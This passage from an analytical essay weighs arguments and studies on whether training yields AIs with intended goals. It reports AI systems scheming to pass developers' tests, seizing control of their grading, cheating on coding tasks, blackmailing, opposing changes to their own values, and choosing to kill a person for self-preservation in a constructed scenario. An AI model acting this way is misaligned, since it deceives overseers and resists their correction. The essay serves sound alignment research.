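As a possible short cut, Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating what fraction of the space of starting values leads to a given final behaviour. This fraction would almost exactly equal the probability that SGD produces that behaviour, but only for a fixed training set-up.

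### A hundred goals

The probability that an AI ends up with the intended goal depends heavily on how the possible goals are weighted. Suppose 100 goals would each lead an AI to do perfectly in training. One is the goal its developers intended. Another is to please the grader, the person or program that scores the AI's work. The other 98 are odd goals, such as making titanium cubes. If all 100 goals have equal weight, the intended goal has a probability of 1%.

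Now suppose that the AI is a tiny network with 20 parameters, each of which can only be on or off. There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible settings. The intended goal requires particular values for ten of the parameters and leaves the other ten free, so its share of the settings is $2^{-10}$. Pleasing the grader requires 11 particular values and has a share of $2^{-11}$. Each odd goal requires all 20 and has a share of $2^{-20}$. Among the settings that do perfectly in training, the intended goal's share is

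$$\frac{2^{-10}}{2^{-10} + 2^{-11} + 98 \times 2^{-20}} = \frac{1024}{1024 + 512 + 98} \approx 63\%.$$

We would get the same answer by weighting the goals by description length, if their descriptions were 10, 11 and 20 bits long.

If pleasing the grader took two fewer bits to specify in a different architecture or language, that goal's weight would rise to $2^{-9}$. The intended goal's share would then fall to $1024/3170$, or about 32%, though it would be no harder to specify than before. Now suppose that the developers of the original network run gradient descent 1,000 times and get the intended goal 450 times, the goal of pleasing the grader 540 times and an odd goal ten times. The table compares the results.

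| Measure | Intended goal | Pleasing the grader | All 98 odd goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per goal | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| Original share or description length | 63% | 31% | 6% |
| With the grader two bits cheaper | 32% | 65% | 3% |
| Frequency in 1,000 invented runs | 45% | 54% | 1% |

The number of odd goals can still matter. If there were 10,000 of them instead of 98, each with a weight of $2^{-20}$, the intended goal's share would fall from 63% to about 9%. Weighting by simplicity protects the intended goal only if the number of complicated alternatives doesn't grow faster than their individual weights shrink.

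The developers' tests change the odds again. For each goal, we multiply the probability that training produces it by the probability that an AI with that goal passes the tests. Suppose the tests catch half of the grader-pleasers in the original case, but every AI with an odd goal is a schemer and passes. Among the AIs that pass, the share with the intended goal rises from 63% to 74%. The share with odd goals also rises slightly, from 6% to 7%, because the tests remove some grader-pleasers but no schemers.

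### When a realistic measure favours the wrong goal

In most rows of the table, the main danger is a simple goal close to the intended one. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on how data shape what networks learn, gives a reason to take this danger seriously. The theory behind it predicts that a learner will sometimes end up with a simple, slightly inaccurate model rather than a more complex, accurate one. The paper warns that, because human values are complex, many datasets may lead networks to learn simplistic and dangerous alternatives.

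To see how this could happen, suppose that it takes 60 bits to specify what the developers want and 40 bits to specify pleasing the grader. Pleasing the grader also fits the data slightly less well, which counts against it by an average of 0.01 bits per training example. After $n$ examples, the weight of pleasing the grader divided by that of the intended goal is

$$2^{\,20 - 0.01n}.$$

Training favours pleasing the grader until there are 2,000 examples, and favours the intended goal after that. But if the two goals lead to different behaviour only in very rare situations, the penalty per example might be a thousand times smaller, and the switch would take two million examples. Those rare situations could be the ones that matter most, such as those in which an AI could seize control of its own grading.

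A bias towards simplicity doesn't prove the optimists right. Byrnes imagines that training picked the simplest possible goal, perhaps something like "blackness". An AI with that goal would obviously not share our values. Davis, who thinks simplicity explains why networks generalise, also accepts that the simplest goal that fits the data may not be the one we want.

Belrose and Pope think the biases of actual networks make scheming less likely. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would be poor at the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming requires. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs do, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape.

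These considerations are the right kind because they are about networks rather than lists of goals, but they seem fairly weak for current language models. A model that writes out its reasoning can take many more steps than a single pass through the network allows. Language models also often have to respond very differently to small changes in the input, since adding the word "not" to a request can reverse its meaning.

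Scheming takes extra computation, which counts against it if training favours fast algorithms. One participant in the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argued that larger networks have room for slower algorithms, so speed matters less in them and simplicity matters more. If so, one of the better reasons not to expect schemers would be weaker for the most capable systems.

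### Goal slots and frogs

The calculations so far have treated a goal as something that training can pick. This would make sense if an AI had a "goal slot" separate from its "goal-achieving engine", a picture Carlsmith finds in some analyses of scheming. If someone replaced the goal in the slot, the engine would immediately start working towards the new one, much as a satnav does when a driver enters a different address.

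Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce such a machine. A machine that could serve any goal would have to keep a lot of information its current goal doesn't need, and couldn't take shortcuts that work only for that goal. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that this flexibility is inefficient. Developers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling one from separately trained parts.

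They also argue that an AI with an explicit internal objective might not pursue it more broadly. Their example is a system that plans operations for a hospital. A language model proposes plans, a second network estimates each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimated risk. If it considered an enormous number of plans, it might tell the staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. Belrose and Pope don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's administrator into cancelling all surgery, because the second network learned from ordinary medical plans, and nothing in that training would lead it to rate blackmail as extremely low-risk.

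This is convincing for the hospital system, which only has to find a plan that looks safe to another network. It is less convincing for an agent whose developers reward it for the actual results of a long series of actions. Such an agent gets more reward for a plan that works than for one that merely resembles past successes, so training could strengthen whatever reasoning finds working plans.

Belrose and Pope themselves think that talk of goals only summarises behaviour, and they support this with an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Where small black dots in the air are usually flies, a frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at black dots will catch the same number of flies, so natural selection can't favour either one. Fodor took this to be a serious problem for the theory of natural selection, since there should be a fact about which frog evolved. Belrose and Pope reply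 that there is no such precise fact, because the frog's aim is fuzzy. Evolution only had to produce frogs that did the right thing in the situations they were likely to meet. They think training has an equally easy task, and that anyone who expects an AI to have a precise but slightly wrong inner goal is repeating Fodor's mistake.

But the situations an animal is likely to meet can change. If someone moves the frog to a room full of floating black specks and no flies, it may starve no matter how fuzzy its aim is. One commenter pointed to human fertility, which had fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea. Evolution gave people desires that led to plenty of surviving children in the ancestral environment, but the same desires now lead to very few.

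Another common reply is that at least some humans seem to have inner goals, and that humans scheme. In the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one participant mentioned test-takers, job-seekers and politicians, who often misrepresent their motives to get ahead. Another doubted that a person's brain contains anything as tidy as a goal slot, but thought that some change to it would make the person consistently pursue different goals. Carlsmith gives the example of buying a flight to New York because he wants to go there. He has a representation of that goal and of how the ticket will help him achieve it. He thinks that if AIs have goals in that sense, it hardly matters whether a philosopher would call them reducible to behaviour.

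These examples show that a learning process can produce schemers, but not how likely training is to do so. A sceptic in the same discussion said that humans scheme because of particular mental machinery, and that the dispute is about whether AIs will develop similar machinery. But it would be strange to ignore the possibility if developers train AIs directly on tasks that require long-term planning.

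Belrose and Pope are right that a list of goals is a poor description of what training produces. Their view doesn't remove the danger, though, and the danger can be stated without mentioning goals. Let $f$ stand for a complete pattern of behaviour, covering what an AI would do in every possible situation, and let $h(f)$ be the probability that an AI with that pattern would kill everyone if people deployed it. The probability of catastrophe after deployment is then

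$$\sum_f P(f \mid \text{training and selection})\,h(f).$$

Belrose and Pope accept that two AIs with different goals must behave differently in some possible situation. A schemer and an honest AI therefore have different patterns of behavior, even if they act identically in training, and we still need to know how probable each pattern is.

### Rare genomes and common legs

Some pessimists accept that the rarity of friendly goals depends on the measure, but reply that they are rare on almost any measure we might choose. In the May 2026 discussion of Bertrand's paradox, a commenter imagined a language model with GPT-2's basic design but a quadrillion layers, and considered every possible setting of its parameters. Some fraction of these networks would probably be superintelligent, and some fraction of those friendly. The commenter expected the friendly fraction to be vanishingly small unless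 someone built a lot of very specific information into the distribution.

That may well be true of untrained networks, but training builds very specific information into the distribution. As an illustration, the commenter suggested that one random superintelligent network in $10^{9999}$ would be friendly. Overcoming those odds takes about 33,000 bits of information, roughly what a computer needs to store 700 words of plain text. Developers train their models on trillions of words. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a random draw is far less likely than one in $10^{9999}$ to produce something that behaves like Pythia 31M, a model that developers made by ordinary training.

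A large amount of information helps only if it is about the right thing. Most of those trillions of words have nothing to do with whether an AI is friendly, and no amount of training data can distinguish between two goals that would lead to the same behaviour in training. The commenter agreed that the outcome depends almost entirely on training. On the same illustrative figures, the chance of a friendly outcome was about 20% if the AI came from a pretrained model and perhaps 50% after post-training. These numbers are alarming, but they come from a judgement about training, and the one in $10^{9999}$ contributes almost nothing to them.

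The essay's author replied to the commenter by comparing friendly AIs to animals with legs. Very few of the possible genomes for an intelligent creature would give it legs, but legs are common among intelligent animals because animals inherit their genomes from earlier animals, and on land those that could walk were more likely to survive. So a trait can be extremely rare in a space of possibilities and still be common among the things a particular process produces.

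This argument fully answers the claim that rarity makes friendliness unlikely under any process, but it doesn't show that training is the right kind of process. A leg helps an animal only if it can carry the animal, so evolution would not favor something that merely looked like a leg. Developers, however, may reward an AI that only appears friendly. Legs can also disappear when conditions change, as they did in the ancestors of whales and snakes, and an AI's situation changes a great deal when its developers deploy it.

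Gyges is more hopeful about the process because successful AI methods need huge amounts of data, and almost all of it comes from people. It would therefore be hard to build an intelligent system without giving it a lot of information about human values. One would have to start by leaving out language. Gyges also sees a tension in the case for doom. Believers in instrumental convergence expect very different minds to come to seek power, so they already accept that the space of minds has some structure, but they don't look for structure that would make good outcomes more likely.

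Gyges allows for exceptions. Training on pure mathematics, or in some kinds of contest between AIs, may involve no human values, and a system trained only in these ways would probably acquire few of them. An AI trained on data about people can also learn values that are bad for people.

The essay still holds that a count should shift our beliefs a little, but by less the further the things counted are from how developers train real systems. On that view, the quadrillion-layer network is better evidence than a list of goals, but worse than a study of networks that developers have trained.

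### The 2025 dispute over inductive bias

Davis made a related complaint in 2025 about an essay that presented much the same case as Yudkowsky and Soares. The essay included a picture with a teal shape for the training data and black shapes for the AIs that training might produce. Many different black shapes fit the teal one, and most look nothing like what the developers had in mind. Davis objected that the essay treated all the black shapes alike, regardless of how complicated they were. Networks have a strong inductive bias towards simple functions, so a pessimist has to explain why a simple function that fits the data would be dangerous.

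Davis considered superintelligence dangerous. He called the situation terrifying, had given copies of the book to two mathematicians, and thought it quite probable that everyone would die. But he objected that the argument also seems to rule out things that already work, such as turning a base model into a helpful assistant.

The essay's author replied that the bias towards simplicity is real and gives some reason for hope, but isn't strong enough to solve the problem. The author thinks nobody knows how to choose data that would make a powerful AI safe, and that anyone who claims to know should have to prove it. Another defender of the book asked why the simplest function should be harmless. An AI might look weird to us because it had learned a simple regularity in the data that we had overlooked. Developers would then still get something they didn't want, and the essay's conclusion would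 stand.

Davis answered that an argument can be bad even if its conclusion is true. All squares are quadrilaterals and all rectangles are quadrilaterals, but it doesn't follow that all squares are rectangles, even though they are. He is right about the argument as the essay presented it. In its example with 100 goals, the essay in effect starts from the 98 odd ones, which have little weight on any measure that accounts for simplicity. The defender's reply is also good, but it concerns the AI that pleases its grader, and it needs evidence about which simple goals training favours.

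Davis asked whether training is "regular", so that developers could predict what a given architecture and dataset will produce, or "chaotic", so that small accidents during training could produce wildly different AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in their book that an AI's preferences might be chaotic enough to differ if someone built it twice. Davis thought neural network research pointed the other way, and mentioned experiments in which models trained on different data developed closely matching internal representations.

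He thinks the greatest risk will come later, when AIs train other AIs on AI-written data, too fast for people to check, and the rewards accidentally reinforce the wrong behaviour. The book's defender replied that most AI companies seem to be planning to train AIs this way. But the accident he describes would be a failure to choose the right data and rewards, and developers could in principle learn about such failures from earlier systems. If training is regular, several runs with the same data and rewards should produce AIs with much the same goals, and all of them could have bad goals.

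## What trained systems show about the spread of goals

Repeated training runs can produce much the same wrong result. An early example is the agent that ran past the coin, described by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained it on randomly generated levels of CoinRun, which contained enemies and obstacles, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. When the coin was moved, the agent usually ignored it and carried on to the right-hand end of the level, where the coin had always been in training. They repeated the training with several random seeds, which determine things like the starting values of the parameters, and got the same behaviour each time.

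An agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it fairly often, so this mistake is easy to overlook. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels reached the coin in 59.1% of the test levels. A baseline agent reached it in 55.5%, and the difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The remedy that Davis mentioned, placing the coin at random, required changing only about 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level.

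The learned goal was harder to correct in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. The agent learned to go to the corner, and even when the cheese could appear elsewhere in that part of the maze, it kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large. In another maze, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training gave it no reason to favour colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the inductive bias.

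The right-hand end, the corner and the colour yellow all coincided with the reward in training, and all are easy for a network to detect. None of them looks like a random pick from the space of goals. But these agents started from random parameters and trained only on their games, whereas a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing before any training with rewards begins.

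### Do separately trained models want the same things?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. From the answers, the researchers worked out an average score $\mu(x)$ for each outcome $x$, and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$ to allow for inconsistent answers. To predict how often a model would choose $x$ over $y$, take the gap $d$ between the two average scores and let $s^2$ be the sum of the two variances. The predicted share is

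$$\Phi(d/s),$$

the part of a standard bell curve that lies below $d/s$. If the average score of $x$ is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

Each model now has a list of 500 scores. The researchers compared the lists by cosine similarity,

$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 if two lists $u$ and $v$ are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose every model's scores were independent random draws centred on zero, like the desires of Gallow's Sia. The similarity of two lists would then be more than 0.1 away from zero only about one time in 40. Mazeika and colleagues found that the models' scores become much more similar as the models become more capable, even across model families. They suspect that the cause is pre-training on overlapping data.

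This is strong evidence against treating a language model's preferences as a random draw, but weaker evidence that the preferences are good. Some agreement is to be expected, because almost any system that learns from human writing will learn that people want less poverty. Some of the preferences were also unpleasant. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were less in favour of AIs having coercive power, but also more opposed to changes in their own values.

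A model's stated preferences may not predict what it does. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested 20 models from ten providers by having them start work on the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model made 900 choices between questions, mostly taken from Quora, in ten categories. The median correlation between two models' rankings of the categories was 0.79, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Two random rankings of ten items agree that closely less than 1% of the time. The models tended to choose questions that asked them to explain concepts, and all 20 tended to avoid those that called for ethical judgements or product recommendations.

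Agreement was weaker for professional work. When the models chose between tasks from nine sectors of the economy, the correlations were around 0.5 to 0.6, and several pairs of models showed no agreement or slight disagreement. Technical and scientific services ranked highest and real estate lowest, for no obvious reason.

The models share tastes that their developers were not quite aiming for. Wang and colleagues let each model write 20 essays about anything it liked. Another language model classified 336 of the 400 essays as contemplative, and the most common theme was memory. The researchers then wrote questions that called for such essays, and nearly every model preferred these questions to every category of real question. The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, and the tedious work that many customers want done. Wang and colleagues suggest that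 training on human ratings used to produce effusive flattery and now produces this less visible form of it. They had no access to the base models, so they couldn't tell which tastes came from pretraining.

The models differed when they had a computer and some free time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

Models from the same family can also disagree. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) compared two of Google's Gemma models on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, and found a correlation of only 0.06 between their preferences. According to the paper, alignment succeeded in the newer, larger model and failed in the older one. Human preferences also included more than one possible target for alignment. A tendency to protect the vulnerable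 explained 59% of people's comparisons, and a tendency to protect people of high status explained another 26%.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that models from one provider usually have more similar values than models from different providers. This suggests that models' values depend on each company's choices as well as on the training text that all companies share.

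These preferences may also have little in common with a final goal. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries shifts with the setting it is working in, and so questions whether a model has one set of values. An agent that badly wanted something would presumably try harder to get it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models do better work for outcomes they rank highly. In 8,400 blind comparisons between work done for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes, more than half were ties, and the rest showed no reliable advantage for the high-ranked ones.

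One explanation, from *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, is that language models take their goals from users' prompts and have no drive of their own to survive or dominate. This would explain the lack of effort better than it would explain the preference for contemplative essays, which appeared when the prompt left the choice open. The evidence so far suggests that language models tend to make fairly similar choices, but nobody has shown that these tendencies are goals the models would pursue by any available means.

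### Narrow training with broad effects

Even if similar training produces similar models, a small change in the training might change them a great deal. In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered an example now known as emergent misalignment, which Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The researchers further trained a well-behaved language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and 6% of the time on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

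Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reproduced the effect in four open models by training them on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security. A separate language model judged 240 of each model's answers to unrelated questions and rated between 17% and 35% of them as misaligned, depending on the model and the subject of the advice. After training on good advice about the same subjects, no model gave more than one misaligned answer in 240.

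The effect is also hard to avoid by adjusting the training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained one model on risky financial advice while varying how the size of the training steps rose and fell. They hoped that some schedule would teach the model the bad advice without making it behave worse in general, but found none that made a meaningful difference. One would expect this if training is regular, but it is not especially reassuring, since a few thousand examples were enough to undo much of the earlier training.

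Vetter and colleagues studied what changes inside the models using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features. Harmful training strengthened features connected with sarcasm, manipulation and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get a model to drop its restrictions. It weakened features connected with refusing requests and with being an assistant. When the researchers strengthened a single feature in a well-behaved Gemma model, 62% of its answers became misaligned. Adjusting features in misaligned models reduced the rate of misaligned answers to about 1% in the best cases.

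They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably make models villainous, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chemistry answers that people had posted on StackOverflow. Both the most popular and the least popular answers made the model broadly misaligned, and the unpopular ones had a stronger effect. Human writing can therefore cause broad misalignment, at least when it takes the form of answers to questions. Since even the popular answers did some harm, part of the effect may be that further training weakens a model's earlier safety training.

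Nadaf's study supports the idea that the bad character existed before the harmful training, though only in one model with 14 billion parameters. In the original model, Nadaf identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguished a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Blocking this pattern throughout the harmful training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model raised them to as much as 45.4%. However, blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach. When Nadaf trained the model on insecure code, 4.5% to 8.0% of its answers were misaligned if the code was presented as teaching material and 1.8% to 5.2% if it was not, the reverse of the original finding.

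*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that talk of malicious personas anthropomorphises the models, and argues that researchers should instead explain the effect by how models generalise from their training data. The two approaches seem compatible. Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.3 between a misaligned model's scores on individual questions and the same model's scores before any post-training. That accounts for only about 9% of the variation, so the training data could explain much of the rest.

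Emergent misalignment moves models towards characters that people would recognise, such as a megalomaniac or a cynic. But the judging method makes it hard to detect anything else, because an answer counts as misaligned only if it is also coherent, and a truly alien answer might seem incoherent to a judge. Between 4% and 18% of the answers in the study by Vetter and colleagues were incoherent after harmful training. Most of these were probably garbled, but a few could have been alien without changing the figures.

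### Characters from human text

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out a general account of why a model would have such characters in it. To predict human writing well, a model has to learn how all sorts of people and fictional characters behave. Post-training then selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. On this account, an example in the training data works as evidence about what the Assistant is like:

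$$P(\text{character} \mid \text{answer}) \propto P(\text{answer} \mid \text{character})\,P(\text{character}).$$

Suppose the Assistant initially has a 1% chance of being malicious and a 99% chance of being decent. A malicious assistant puts a security hole in someone's code half the time, and a decent one does so by mistake one time in a hundred. The probability of malice rises to about 34% after one insecure program and 96% after a second. Real training adjusts the model much more gradually, but the example shows how training on a narrow task could change the Assistant's behaviour in general. If the user had asked for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would be equally likely to write it, and the probability of malice would stay at 1%. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why the harm largely disappears when the prompt requests the bad behaviour.

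Marks and colleagues also describe an experiment in which someone started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued the sentence with "making paperclips". Its training probably never rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are the standard example in stories about AI catastrophe. They also cite Tice and colleagues, who found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pretraining data makes the resulting assistant behave worse, and that adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs makes it behave better.

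If this account is right, the possibilities that matter are the characters in human writing, a far smaller and more orderly collection than the space of all possible minds. Arbitrary goals such as maximizing paperclips would then be less likely, but villainous goals would remain a concern because literature has plenty of villains. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. The system behind the Assistant might only predict text, or it might have aims of its own and play the part when that is useful. They also warn that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, so research could make models look more human than they are.

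### Two readings of the same behaviour

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the start-up Mechanize, examine six kinds of AI misbehaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares list as signs of "alien drives". These include blackmail, cheating on coding tasks, and an episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. In another case, several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed. They point out that all of this behaviour is recognisably human.

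They are right that the list is poor evidence of alien motives. But as one commenter on their essay pointed out, a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could also be a disaster, so human-like motives wouldn't make an AI safe.

Barnett and colleagues also call the thesis of alien goals unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to talk as if it were friendly, whatever its motives, because its training rewards friendly talk. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might likewise be planning to poison everyone, but nobody would take that idea seriously without specific evidence.

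The comparison leaves out how we know that colleagues are safe. A poisoned cookie looks like any other, so we trust a colleague's cookies mainly because we have long experience of colleagues. We have much less experience of AIs, and none of AIs that could kill people and get away with it. The studies of preferences and personas supply some of the missing evidence, but we still have better grounds for trusting colleagues.

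The criticism that the argument is unfalsifiable is partly fair, because no current experiment can show what a superintelligence would do. But researchers can test the suggestion that building the same AI twice might produce different preferences. The coin agents and the similar preferences of separately trained models both count against it, at least for systems like these.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that current AIs have strange motives, but gives several reasons to doubt that they are entirely alien. Pretraining gives a model concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early, so later training is more likely to build its motives from them. Fairly basic methods have also produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations. Carlsmith complains that pessimists count every strange incident as evidence that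 alignment is hard without counting the lack of incidents as evidence that it is easy. When he wrote it, he had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a really strange long-term goal.

Carlsmith also argues that alien motives need not be dangerous. Image classifiers make mistakes no person would make, yet they are reliable enough to be useful, even on pictures unlike those in their training. An AI might similarly refuse to seize power for reasons that would seem bizarre to us. He accepts that value is fragile when a powerful agent optimises the whole future, but argues that developers can aim instead for AIs that follow instructions and reject opportunities to go rogue. Such an AI only has to behave safely in the situations it actually meets.

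This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI's values must be exactly right. It depends on AIs continuing to refuse in new situations, and Carlsmith admits that strange motives make this harder to predict. He says relying on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives would be extremely dangerous, and that developers who have to do so should move to something better as fast as they can.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer on If Anyone Builds It that friendly behaviour is a balance between many internal forces. This balance depends on the AI's intelligence and inputs, so it could shift if the AI became smarter or gained control over its surroundings. They compare this to the human diet, which has changed enormously since our tastes evolved.

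### Evolution and breeding

The comparison with evolution is their main evidence that such a shift would be large. The desire for sex once led to many children, but contraception now lets people satisfy it without having any. Yudkowsky and Soares add the example of sperm and egg banks, which could give a person hundreds of offspring, yet there are no long queues to donate.

They also ran an online poll, which they say nobody should take too seriously. It asked people whether they would pay a dollar to have a million children around the world born with one of their own chromosomes. Each child normally gets 23 chromosomes from each parent, so this would spread as much genetic material as having about 43,000 children, twice the number that Yudkowsky and Soares give. About 49% of the more than 1,500 respondents said no.

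Carlsmith notes that evolution couldn't have made our ancestors want genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it, but a language model does have a concept of helpfulness. Barnett and colleagues add that evolution can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They think training is more like a child's upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to agree.

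The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed animal breeding as another alternative to evolution, because developers, like breeders and unlike evolution, choose what to select for. He thinks that if people had bred humans for friendliness and obedience, they would quite likely have succeeded, at least in the range of situations humans now face. The process might eventually fail, but perhaps only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

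A defender of Yudkowsky and Soares replied with the example of tigers. Their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so natural selection made tigers hard for deer to see but left them bright orange to us. Dog breeders do better than natural selection but still get surprises, such as pugs' breathing problems. On this view, training controls only the qualities that developers think to measure, and an AI can vary in far more ways than a dog. Davis answered that developers can specify billions of examples of what they want, which no dog breeder can do, and that nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English.

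The breeding analogy seems better, partly because it allows for failures like the pug. The models that avoid giving unwelcome answers may be a mild case of such a failure. If Wang and colleagues are right about the cause, developers selected against flattery they could see and got a kind they weren't looking for. They still got most of what they aimed for, since the same models strongly preferred questions where they could be especially helpful and avoided those that might lead to harm. But a pug can't do much damage with the traits its breeders overlooked, so we can't infer much from the analogy about how many such traits a very powerful AI would have, or whether any of them would be lethal.

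### How far the sample reaches

All of this evidence comes from systems much weaker than the ones in the argument, and there is less of it than the number of models suggests. Companies train on overlapping text, use similar methods and release only the models that do well enough in their tests. If $n$ models have outcomes with a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair, they provide about as much information on the average outcome as

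$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent models. With 20 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. Similar models are good evidence about what the current recipe produces and poor evidence about what a different one would.

Developers are already doing more reinforcement learning, and Marks and colleagues ask whether models will remain like characters from human text as this continues. One reader, commenting on the version of their essay posted to the forum LessWrong as *the persona selection model*, pointed to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which reinforcement learning comes to use more computing power than pretraining. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever behavior works, so with enough of it a model could acquire motives that no human character has. It could also strengthen the Assistant's existing motives, and nobody yet knows which is more likely.

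Preferences also seem to change with capability. When Wang and colleagues compared the models' choices of professional work, models of similar capability tended to agree, and more capable models disliked tedious work more. Someone who had studied only the weak models would therefore have made some wrong predictions about the strong ones, and developers have since released models more capable than any in the study.

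Stronger models are also better at recognising tests. Wang and colleagues think this matters less for their experiments than for most, because it isn't obvious which task a tester would want the model to choose. It matters a great deal for tests of whether a model would do something harmful, because the right answer is usually obvious.

Finally, no present model has had the chance to take over the world, so none has shown what it would do if it could. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it is strong enough and developers can no longer correct their mistakes. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the gap is so sharp. They say AIs will pass through a stage in which they are hard to shut down but can't conquer the world, as Microsoft is now, and people can observe problems and fix them. Each generation would then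 make the sample of trained systems more representative, provided that the problems become visible before an AI can hide them.
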